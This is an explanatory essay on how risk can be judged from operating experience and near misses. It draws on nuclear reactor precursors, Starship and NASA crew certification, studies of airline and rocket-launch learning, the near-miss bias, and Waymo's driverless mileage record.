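Precursor counts depend on how analysts choose and model events. Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from them because both the selection rules and the models changed repeatedly. Starting with the 1992 events, for instance, analysts credited plants with backup equipment that earlier models had left out, so the same event could receive a lower probability than it would have a few years before.

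Recent figures are more mixed than the long decline suggests. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. But two of them account for about 65 per cent of the total risk, and the index of combined precursor risk has no significant trend over the decade. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, equalling the highest three-year count on record. In its assessment for 2025, the NRC placed five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which brings extra inspections (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

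### Davis-Besse in 2002

Davis-Besse also had the most alarming American near miss since Three Mile Island. Reactor coolant contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. For several years, coolant leaked through cracks in a nozzle on top of the reactor vessel, and the acid ate a hole through more than 15 centimetres of steel. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only the vessel's stainless-steel lining was holding back the coolant. *US Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* (Sullivan, 2011) describes this lining as "pencil-thin".

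The NRC had warned plants about boric acid corrosion in 1988. Staff at Davis-Besse had seen deposits on the vessel head, and rust particles had repeatedly clogged filters in the reactor building. In 2001, after another plant found cracked nozzles, the NRC wanted similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner negotiated a delay until February 2002.

The plant's record of steady operation showed little of this, because corrosion does not cause a shutdown until something breaks. People saw the precursors but treated them as maintenance problems and kept the reactor running. The NRC later estimated that the damage and other faults present at the time had raised the probability of core damage by about six in 1,000, well above its threshold for a significant precursor.

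### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. Its emergency generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of them and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

Fukushima Daiichi's flood protection assumed a tsunami of about six metres. In 2008 engineers working for its owner, TEPCO, calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres on part of the site. They relied on an official assessment that a major earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench. Managers doubted that assumption and asked for further study instead of building new defences. Operating experience had also provided a warning. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled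 some of its safety equipment, showing that water could defeat several supposedly separate systems at once.

Fukushima's own operating record could not have shown whether a tsunami as large as the one in 2011 was rare enough to ignore. The plant had run for 40 years without one, but by the 3/n rule that only puts the rate below about one in 13 years. The useful evidence was geological and historical, and to act on it, managers would have had to spend money on a hazard that nobody at the plant had experienced.

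Such a flood is also a common-cause failure, because one wave can disable every generator below its waterline.

### Core melts in the world record

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Leaving aside some early and experimental reactors, five cores had melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one core melted per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700. The accident rate is better for estimating how often accidents happen, because the three Fukushima meltdowns had the same cause and so were not independent. With only three accidents, its 95 per cent confidence range runs from about one in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000.

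Models of modern American plants typically give a core-damage rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 reactor-years. The world record is therefore worse than most of these models predict, though its confidence range overlaps with the upper part of theirs. The comparison is also rough, because Chernobyl had a design that no American power plant uses and Fukushima faced an unusually severe tsunami hazard. A model of a well-protected plant may be right even if the world average is much higher. But the models, unlike the world record, omit any accident sequence that nobody thought of and understate the hazards that analysts wrongly dismissed.

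American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melted core. At the earlier rate of one per 432 reactor-years, there would have been about nine, and the chance of none would be about one in 10,000. But the earlier rate comes from a single accident and may have been far too high, so this record does not prove that the plants became much safer. Even if the risk had stayed constant throughout, a single melted core would have had about a one in ten chance of falling within the first 432 reactor-years. The decline in serious precursors is stronger evidence of improvement because it rests on dozens of events instead of one, although some of the decline may come from changes in how analysts counted them.

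## Rockets: testing to failure and certifying crews on flight history

A test rocket carries nobody, and the authorities can usually keep people away from the area beneath it, so its developer can accept failures that the owner of a nuclear plant could not. That freedom ends when astronauts go aboard, and a space agency must judge the rocket on a far shorter flight record than an airliner's.

### Why a developer may choose to lose rockets

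Suppose a test rocket costs $100 million and has an even chance of surviving its next flight. Another year of analysis would raise that chance to 90 per cent, but the development programme costs $1 billion a year. Waiting cuts the expected loss of hardware from $50 million to $10 million, so the developer would spend $1 billion to save $40 million. The calculation changes if the rocket carries a crew or an irreplaceable spacecraft.

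A rocket's sensors transmit measurements until it breaks up, so engineers can often work out what failed without recovering the wreckage. Some of what they learn is hard to learn on the ground. After a Starship exploded in January 2025, SpaceX found that vibration had been several times stronger in flight than in testing, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's Starship rocket loses control on its 9th launch* (2025).

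Operators must still demonstrate safety in advance for people outside the programme. Before the FAA licenses a launch, the operator must calculate where debris could fall and show that it expects no more than one public casualty in 10,000 launches. If the rocket strays off course, an onboard system destroys it.

### Starship's first fifteen flights

Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, has a booster with 33 engines and an upper stage with six. SpaceX intends to catch both stages with mechanical arms on the launch tower and reuse them.

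| Flight | Date | Booster | Upper stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2023 | Lost in ascent | Lost with the booster |
| 2 | November 2023 | Lost after separation | Lost in ascent |
| 3 | March 2024 | Lost near landing | Lost in re-entry |
| 4 | June 2024 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 5 | October 2024 | Caught | Controlled splashdown |
| 6 | November 2024 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
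| 7 | January 2025 | Caught | Lost in ascent |
| 8 | March 2025 | Caught | Lost in ascent |
| 9 | May 2025 | Lost near landing | Lost control in space |
| 10 | August 2025 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 11 | October 2025 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 12 | May 2026 | Hit the sea at high speed | Controlled splashdown |
| 13 | July 2026 | Hit the sea at high speed | Controlled splashdown |
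| 14 | September 2026 | Controlled splashdown | Reached orbit, controlled splashdown |
| 15 | November 2026 | Diverted to the sea | Reached orbit, caught |

Before launch, the first two Starship stages went through at least 15 tests at very low temperatures and ten engine firings, according to Weber (2025), *Ten flights in, the Starship Program has had successes and failures*. Even so, three engines were out at lift-off, and fires burned through wiring that the booster needed for control. SpaceX had also gambled that the concrete under the pad would survive one launch without water cooling, but the exhaust dug a crater beneath the pad. The most worrying failure was in the destruct system, which protects people on the ground. Its charges made holes in the tanks, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. SpaceX then doubled the charges, gave the booster a fire-suppression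 system and rebuilt the pad with water cooling.

Some repairs took two attempts. On Flight 2, ice from the booster's tanks got into the engine pumps, so SpaceX fitted filters. On Flight 3, ice may have blocked the filters. SpaceX added more protection, and Weber reports no repeat of the problem by Flight 10.

Fires around the upper stage's engines were harder to eliminate. On Flight 2 the stage caught fire while dumping spare oxygen, and SpaceX moved the dump to after engine shutdown. On Flight 7 vibration caused propellant leaks and another fire. On Flight 8 an engine failure started a fire at almost the same point in the ascent. SpaceX called the last two failures "distinctly different". They probably did begin differently, but in all three cases propellant escaped around the engines and caught fire. Fixing one source of escaping propellant does not protect the stage from others. After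 Flight 8 SpaceX tightened important engine joints and added a nitrogen system to make leaked propellant less likely to ignite. No upper stage has been lost in ascent since.

New versions brought new failures. SpaceX introduced a second version of the upper stage on Flight 7, after three consecutive controlled splashdowns, and lost the first three it flew. A third version of the whole rocket first flew on Flight 12, and this time the booster did worse, with many of its engines failing to restart for the return. The FAA required a mishap investigation, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). SpaceX had caught three boosters of earlier versions but has caught none of the four new ones. Malik's *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch* (2026) reports that a SpaceX spokesman, speaking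 during the mission, blamed a guidance and navigation problem for that booster's abandoned return. Other accounts say the booster was short of propellant.

The upper stage has meanwhile improved. It has come down under control six times in a row, and on 14 November 2026 the tower caught an upper stage for the first time, after more than 22 hours in flight, as Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reported. But on the previous flight one of the stage's engines shut down early, and SpaceX then cut the flight short.

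### Debris and diverted aircraft

The economic case for losing rockets depends on the developer bearing the loss. On 16 January 2025, Starship's Flight 7 broke up over busy Caribbean airspace. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), in *We're Too Close to the Debris*, used flight data to identify 21 airliners that appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger area. The area stayed closed for 86 minutes, and debris damaged none of the airliners. But one jet ran low on fuel after a Starship explosion forced it to reroute, and its pilot declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through a debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA had predicted that launches would cause "minor or minimal" disruption.

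SpaceX launched Flight 8 seven weeks later, before the investigation into Flight 7 had closed, according to The Space Review. The upper stage exploded again, and this time four Florida airports issued ground stops, as Australian Aviation's *Raptor engine failure caused Starship explosion* reported. Launching quickly made sense for SpaceX, which wanted the data, but much of the added risk fell on airline passengers who had no say and gained nothing from the test.

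Outsiders can learn little from these events. Vogell and Philip obtained a heavily redacted mishap report for *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (2026), which shows that SpaceX used tourists' videos to help track the debris. The FAA refused to release information that would show where the debris fell. The agency has since warned that rocket launches could "significantly reduce safety" for aircraft. SpaceX plans up to 76 launches a year, so even a one in 20 chance of a break-up would mean nearly four break-ups a year.

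### How NASA exchanges flights for analysis

NASA buys launches for its robotic spacecraft from private companies. Its policy directive NPD 8610.7D (NASA, 2008) sets out how much design review a rocket's flight history can replace. The directive sorts rockets into three risk categories. A new rocket can qualify for Category 1 (high risk) without having flown. Categories 2 and 3 have three routes to certification, and the routes with fewer flights require more analysis.

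The 3/n rule is too crude for so few flights, so the table uses the exact calculation it approximates. At 95 per cent confidence, n successes in a row support a reliability of at least r, where rⁿ = 0.05 (or 0.5 for 50 per cent confidence).

| Category | Successful flights required | NASA's main checks on the design | Reliability at 50% confidence | Reliability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
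| 2, medium risk | 6 in a row | Assessment of design reliability | 89% | 61% |
| 2, medium risk | 3, at least 2 in a row | Also a design certification review, audits and independent checks of the company's analyses | 79% | 37% |
| 2, medium risk | 1 | Also audits, full test results and review boards for the rocket's subsystems | 50% | 5% |
| 3, low risk | 14 in a row | Assessment of design reliability | 95% | 81% |
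| 3, low risk | 6, at least 3 in a row | Also a design certification review, audits and independent checks of the company's analyses | 89% | 61% |
| 3, low risk | 3, at least 2 in a row | Also audits, independent checks, subsystem review boards and an analysis of how the whole rocket could fail | 79% | 37% |

The calculated figures assume no failures, although four of the routes do not require an unbroken record. NASA quotes the 89 and 95 per cent figures and notes that they hold at only 50 per cent confidence. A rocket that fails one launch in ten has a 23 per cent chance of succeeding 14 times in a row. Showing 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence would take 59 successful flights in a row.

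NASA argues that its actual confidence is appreciably higher, because the calculation is based only on whether each flight succeeded. NASA's engineers also check whether the rocket performed within predicted limits, and the company must resolve every anomaly. This is a good argument, since two successful flights can differ greatly in how close they came to failure. But the directive gives no figure for the difference in confidence. In Category 3, a design certification review, audits and independent checks replace eight flights, and treating them as equivalent rests on engineering judgement.

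NASA requires more evidence of a rocket's reliability when the payload is more valuable. Europa Clipper, a flagship mission to one of Jupiter's moons, needed a Category 3 rocket, while small, cheap spacecraft such as the TROPICS storm-watching satellites may fly on Category 1 rockets, according to NASA (2023). In June 2022 a rocket built by the start-up Astra failed and destroyed two TROPICS satellites. Still, the arrangement lets new companies build up a flight record on payloads whose loss NASA can accept.

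The flights must also use the same combination of main stages, and a major upgrade may require more flights. Starship's last six controlled returns would support a success rate of at least 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, if the upper stage had stayed the same. Only four were of the current version, which lowers the figure to 47 per cent. A launch failure does not automatically cancel a certificate if NASA's reviewers agree with the company about the cause and the repair.

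NASA revalidated the directive in May 2023. It does not cover crewed missions or the agency's own Space Launch System.

### Certifying Falcon 9 for astronauts

Before SpaceX could launch astronauts on its Falcon 9 rocket, NASA required seven successful flights of the version they would use, with its design frozen. SpaceX had been changing the rocket frequently. One Falcon 9 had broken up in flight in 2015, and another had exploded on the pad in 2016 during preparations for an engine test, when a helium tank inside its oxygen tank failed. The seven flights had to use redesigned helium tanks.

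Seven successes in a row support a reliability of 91 per cent at 50 per cent confidence, or 65 per cent at 95 per cent. NASA set a far stricter requirement for the whole mission, allowing at most a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew during the launch, up to 210 days in orbit and the return. Shortly before the first crewed flight in May 2020, NASA estimated the risk for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule at 1 in 276.

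By the 3/n rule, showing from flights alone that a spacecraft meets the 1 in 270 requirement would take about 810 missions without a loss, or roughly 200 years at four missions a year. Even 50 per cent confidence would take 187 missions. Crew Dragon had carried people on about 20 missions by early 2026, all without a death. That record barely distinguishes a spacecraft that exactly meets the requirement from one as dangerous as the Space Shuttle, which lost two crews in 135 missions. The first would have a 93 per cent chance of such a record, and the second a 74 per cent chance.

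NASA therefore calculates its estimate with a model that combines the probabilities of separate failures, much as reactor analysts do. For example, if the rocket fails once in 200 launches and the capsule's escape system saves the crew nine times in ten, launch failures kill a crew once in 2,000 missions. Operating experience is good evidence for the rocket's failure rate. Falcon 9 completed more than 300 consecutive missions before an upper stage failed in July 2024, and most of those missions carried only satellites.

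There is much less evidence for the second number. SpaceX has tested Crew Dragon's escape system in flight only once, in January 2020. Nine months earlier, a capsule exploded on a test stand because propellant had leaked past a valve in the escape system. Nobody was aboard, and SpaceX replaced the valves with seals that burst open only when the system fires. Satellite launches also provide no evidence about the months a capsule spends docked at the space station, where tiny pieces of debris are among the main hazards.

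### The Shuttle, Starliner and Artemis II

NASA has required very different amounts of flight experience before putting people aboard its spacecraft.

| Spacecraft | Earlier uncrewed orbital or lunar flights | First crewed flight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | None | April 1981 | Retired in 2011 |
| Crew Dragon | 1 | May 2020 | In regular service |
| Starliner | 2 | June 2024 | No crew since the first |
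| Orion, on the Space Launch System | 1 on this rocket | April 2026 | Next flight planned for 2027 |

The Shuttle's designers relied on pilots to land it, so an uncrewed test would have needed extra automation. (The Soviet Union flew its similar shuttle, Buran, without a crew in 1988.) NASA used analysis and ground tests instead, and fitted ejection seats for the first few flights. Decades later, its analysts estimated that each early mission had roughly a one in ten chance of killing the crew, and each of the last ones about one in 90. The early estimate may be too high, since at that risk the Shuttle would have had only an 8 per cent chance of completing the 24 missions before the loss of Challenger in 1986. But even a risk several times lower would have been a strong reason to fly the first mission without a crew.

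Boeing's Starliner had more uncrewed tests than Crew Dragon but still malfunctioned with a crew aboard. On the first test, in 2019, its clock was 11 hours off, and it used so much propellant that it could not reach the space station. While it was in orbit, engineers found and corrected a second software error that could have made the capsule collide with its discarded service module. The second test reached the station in 2022, although several thrusters failed. NASA put two astronauts on the next flight without having established why the thrusters had failed. Five thrusters shut down as the capsule approached the station, and helium leaked from the propulsion system.

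NASA couldn't show that the thrusters would work on the way home, so it brought Starliner back without its crew in September 2024. The capsule landed safely, but one safe landing does not show that the risk was acceptable. The astronauts returned in a Crew Dragon the following March, after nine months on a mission planned to last about eight days. In November 2025 NASA and Boeing agreed that the next flight would carry only cargo, and in February 2026 NASA classified the crewed test as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The two earlier flights had shown early signs of the problems, but those signs were useful only if the causes were found before anyone went aboard.

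Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon after a single previous flight of its rocket and capsule together. On that flight, in 2022, the heat shield of the capsule, Orion, lost pieces of charred material in more than 100 places. Engineers reproduced the damage on the ground and concluded that trapped gas had cracked the material. NASA had already built the next capsule's heat shield, so it kept that shield and changed the re-entry path to avoid the conditions that had caused the cracking. The crew returned safely in April 2026.

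NASA's rules for robotic missions require a rocket to have at least three successful flights before it launches a flagship probe, but the Space Launch System carried people after one. The comparison is a little unfair, because an escape system can save a crew from a failing rocket, and earlier versions of the engines and boosters had already flown on the Shuttle. The crew returned safely, but the new re-entry path has been flown only once, and most of the confidence in it comes from the ground tests. NASA now plans a docking test in Earth orbit in 2027, before attempting a crewed landing on the Moon in 2028.

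### Waiting for experience before regulating

Private passengers have no equivalent of NASA's certification. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from making rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, though the agency still regulates the danger to everyone else. The main exception to the ban covers designs or practices that have already caused a death or serious injury, or an event that came close to causing one. Companies must tell paying passengers about the risks, including that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must consent in writing. The ban was due to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently in 2024, and it now expires on 1 January 2028.

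Supporters call it a learning period. Commercial spacecraft have included capsules on small rockets, rocket planes released from aircraft, and orbital capsules, and a rule written for one could be useless or harmful for another. Adopting detailed standards early might also lock in designs that engineers would soon have improved. Like mountaineers, passengers volunteer for an activity they know is dangerous.

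Opponents reply that experience is accumulating too slowly to justify waiting. A hundred flights of one design without a death would show only that the risk is below about 3 per cent per flight, and the actual flights are divided among several designs. Passengers can't give well-informed consent to a risk that the company can't estimate. The moratorium also doesn't require competing companies to share reports of their near misses, as airline pilots and nuclear operators do. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, recommended in 2023 that Congress let the moratorium expire.

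Some hazards can also be found without waiting for an accident. In October 2014 the co-pilot of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane built for space tourism, unlocked its movable tail too early on a test flight. Air loads forced the tail up and the vehicle broke apart, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The NTSB blamed the builder, Scaled Composites, for failing to protect against a single human error. Virgin Galactic, which planned to carry the tourists, then added a device to prevent early unlocking. A rule requiring companies to look for such single errors could have been written without any flight history, and it would not have dictated the vehicle's shape.

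## How organisations learn from failures and misread near misses

Congress postponed safety rules for commercial spaceflight so that experience could accumulate, but experience improves safety only if people draw the right lesson from it. Babcock & Wilcox's training department drew the wrong lesson from the 1977 Davis-Besse event because the event had ended well. Researchers have looked for this kind of mistake in airline and rocket-launch records, and in experiments on how people judge near misses.

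### Airlines that had varied accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether airlines learn more from accidents with varied causes or from those that repeat the same cause. They studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, poor maintenance and turbulence. They then scored the variety of causes. The score is zero if all the causes belong to one category and rises as they spread across more. An accident with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

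The researchers compared how varied the causes of each airline's events were over the previous three years with its later rate of accidents and incidents, allowing for its size, age, profits and number of past events. The average rate was about 4.1 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between airlines) in the variety of causes within individual events was associated with a later rate 0.88 lower. The same increase in variety across all of an airline's events was associated with a rate 1.66 lower.

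One airline executive gave researchers an example of how varied accidents might help an airline learn. Within a year, a pilot at the airline had an accident after taking off without de-icing, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace engine covers, so both engines lost oil in flight. Had the airline seen only pilots skipping de-icing, it might have blamed the pilots and looked no further. Because the two events were so different, managers looked for a common cause and found that the airline's emphasis on punctual departures had encouraged everyone to rush. The wider data fit this explanation, since airlines with more varied accidents later had fewer pilot errors. Repeated experience of one cause reduced later accidents from that cause only when it was the sole cause.

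The benefit of variety did not appear at the largest airlines, which already had the lowest event rates. They seemed to improve with the experience of the whole industry, perhaps through new technology, regulation or other airlines' accidents. The variety of an airline's accidents is also hard to separate from their number, because the two rise together. Haunschild and Sullivan add that some of the decline in pilot errors may reflect investigators becoming less inclined to blame pilots.

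### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

In 2010 Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published a study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. It covered more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that they found past failures made later failures less likely, but saw little significant learning from success, although they accepted that it might occur elsewhere. They also estimated that after a year organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, organisations would lose half of what they learned from failures in about six years, and half of what they learned from successes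 in less than eight months.

These results may partly be an artefact of the statistical method. Studies of this kind often relate the chance of failure on the next attempt to the numbers of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, applied this method to 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure. The data contained no learning, but the method still produced strong evidence of learning from failure.

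We can see why by cutting such a record after each failure. Every piece except perhaps the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within a piece, the failure therefore always comes when the count of successes is highest, so the method estimates that successes make failure more likely. But the overall failure rate is not rising, so the method must offset this by estimating that each failure makes the next one less likely.

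Bennett and Snyder examined liver transplants in the United States. With the usual method, they again found learning from failure, but they found about twice as much when they replaced the real deaths with random ones. They designed a test that avoids this problem and applied it to about 111,600 transplants. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die within a day, by about 0.7 percentage points on a base of roughly 1 per cent.

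The corrected test covers only the next few operations, so it could miss lessons that take months to put into practice. Launch organisations may also learn more from each failure, since they often stop to investigate before flying again. Bennett and Snyder say that their findings do not refute the earlier studies, and that some may have avoided the problem because their methods differed. They list both the launch study and the airline study among those that used similar models. The problem seems more serious for the launch study, because its main result compares running totals of successes and failures, while Haunschild and Sullivan's main result concerns the variety of causes within a three-year window.

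### What the records of survivors leave out

An industry can improve without any organisation in it learning. Imagine 100 launch companies that never change. Half lose 5 per cent of their rockets and half lose 30 per cent, so the average failure rate is 17.5 per cent. If companies close after losing two or more of their first five rockets, about 75 remain, with an average failure rate of about 14 per cent.

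Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each organisation with its own past. Haunschild and Sullivan repeated their analysis this way and got the same main results. But an airline that has had a run of bad luck will probably do better afterwards even if it changes nothing. Accidents also bring new orders from regulators and pressure from insurers, so a lower accident rate does not show that the airline itself understood what went wrong. And when a company closes after a disaster, it leaves no later record to show whether it would have learned.

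These studies also provide little evidence about catastrophes. Fatal accidents were too rare for Haunschild and Sullivan to analyse separately, so they combined them with events that caused only injury or damage. An organisation may learn well from frequent small losses and still be unprepared for a kind of accident it has never had.

### Near misses that airlines overlook

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied which events led US airlines to become safer between 1990 and 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

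According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category known to have caused accidents. The near misses studied included faulty cockpit displays, poor handling while slowing down after landing, and false alarms, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* (2016). Relying on past accidents in this way is a serious weakness, because a warning is most valuable for a kind of accident that has not happened yet.

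On 5 March 2000 the pilots of Southwest flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The aircraft ran off the end, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Such approaches had ended safely before, and each success made the next one seem more normal. The Space Shuttle accidents are the best-known examples of tolerated warnings.

### The near-miss bias

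In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether near misses themselves make people take more risks. They had students manage the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. All the students saw data on past failures, but one group also received a paragraph about near misses. Students who learned of near misses that had ended well went on to make riskier choices.

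Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. People count a near miss as a success and feel safer, even if the calculated probability of failure has not changed. Their experiments assigned participants at random, so they give stronger evidence of cause and effect than the airline records, but students in a simulation do not face the consequences that pilots or plant managers do.

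Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes, which found that people underestimated future danger when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The researchers call this a resilient near miss, and use "vulnerable" for one that people see as a disaster that almost happened. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures which interpretation a person tends towards. Its scores helped to predict how people responded to a near-disaster scenario, so two managers may draw opposite lessons from the same report.

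### "The defences worked" and "the defences nearly failed"

A near miss can be read as evidence of danger or of safety, and both interpretations can be partly right. For an accident to happen, a hazard must reach the last defence, and that defence must fail. A near miss suggests that the hazard reaches the last defence more often than people thought, but also that the defence is somewhat more reliable than they feared.

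Suppose engineers do not know whether a hazard reaches the last defence once in 1,000 flights or once in 100,000. They also do not know whether the defence then fails once in 100 times or every other time. If they consider all the combinations equally likely, the accident risk is

0.000505 × 0.255 ≈ 0.00013, or 1.3 per 10,000 flights.

On the next flight, the hazard reaches the defence and the defence holds. This is 100 times as likely if the hazard is common, but only about twice as likely if the defence is reliable. The updated risk is

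0.00099 × 0.174 ≈ 0.00017, or 1.7 per 10,000 flights.

Engineers who consider only the defence would conclude that the risk had fallen by about a third, when it had risen by about a third. But if they had already known how often the hazard arose, they would have been right to feel mildly reassured.

To decide between the readings, investigators therefore need to know how often the hazard arises and how often the defence has stopped it. A few successes are weak evidence that the defence is reliable. Concorde's tyre failures had punctured fuel tanks six times without starting a fire, but by the exact form of the 3/n rule, that record was compatible with a fire in up to 39 per cent of punctures.

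Investigators of a near miss need to know what prevented the accident and whether it would do so again. At Davis-Besse in 1977, the second valve was a real defence, but the reactor's low power was luck. Investigators can imagine changing one such detail at a time and ask whether the event would still have ended safely. They should also check whether the fault that disabled the first defences could have disabled the last one.

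In an example from Georgetown University, four airports tracked aircraft on the ground for a month. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Interactions between aircraft | Within three seconds of collision | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
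| Minneapolis-St Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |

The researchers asked whether Atlanta was more dangerous than Minneapolis or better at handling aircraft close together. They reported that near collisions were 31 per cent more frequent in Atlanta, but by the counts in the table, near collisions were 11 per cent less frequent there, a difference that chance could easily explain. Memphis had a much higher rate, although it had the fewest cases. Even there, investigators cannot tell from the counts alone whether the crews were skilful or lucky. They would also need to know whether the crews had seen each other and how much room they had left to stop.

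### Learning from one event

Some organisations have too few accidents, or even near misses, to calculate rates. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued that such organisations can still learn by studying each event in more detail, from more points of view, and by working out how it might have ended differently. Nuclear analysts, for example, calculate how likely a precursor event was to end in a damaged core.

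A detailed study of one event can show how an accident could happen, but it provides little evidence of how often one will. People may also agree on a wrong explanation, and the other outcomes investigators imagine for the event are only as reliable as their understanding of the system. Including less serious events enlarges the sample. According to Haunschild and Sullivan, the nine largest US airlines each averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996.

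### What helps organisations notice

People will not report a near miss if they expect punishment. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said perhaps 2 to 5 per cent, but admitted that their organisations treated 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy. In American aviation, reported near misses fell to 231 in 1972, when a promise of immunity for those who reported them expired, according to the Cato Institute. A fall like this does not show whether flying has become safer.

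Managers can also encourage people to recognise near misses despite their good outcomes. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* examined anomaly reports from NASA's uncrewed missions. Staff reported more near misses when the organisation placed more emphasis on safety and when the project had more at stake. In follow-up laboratory experiments, both factors also made people more likely to distinguish near misses from successes.

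More near-miss reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, because someone still has to act on them. Demich, Haas and McGuire note in *The use of workers' near-miss reports to improve organizational management* that most companies require them, but that it is unclear how they affect later safety measures.

Outside investigators can help because they did not make the decisions they are examining and can publish what they find. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved after other airlines' accidents, which fits this explanation, although the finding does not separate the effect of investigations from that of publicity or new rules. Investigators also need to look before an accident happens, but the NTSB analysed the FAA's records of close approaches over Washington only after the 2025 collision.

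## Driverless cars: a fleet running shared software

Driverless taxis in a fleet share the same software, so engineers can use one car's mistake to correct all of them, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. The largest American test of this approach is the fleet run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### How many miles would be enough

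In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

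This is the least demanding version of the question, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure the rate accurately, and to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the cars were 20 per cent safer than people:

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show from a clean record that the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
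| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

RAND's 2016 report "Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not show before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars would cause few enough deaths. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

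By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its fleet was already covering more than 4 million miles a week at the time of an earlier company update, so it almost certainly passed 275 million in July. But it drove most of those miles while carrying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release still holds.

Passing 275 million miles does not show that the cars match human drivers on deaths either, because Waymo's record includes at least one. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death counts because the human death rate also includes crashes that a driver could not have prevented. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

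### Waymo's record on injuries

Injuries are common enough to compare directly between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's researchers count the company's crashes reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, regardless of fault. Their benchmark is the crash rate of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, calculated from police reports. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

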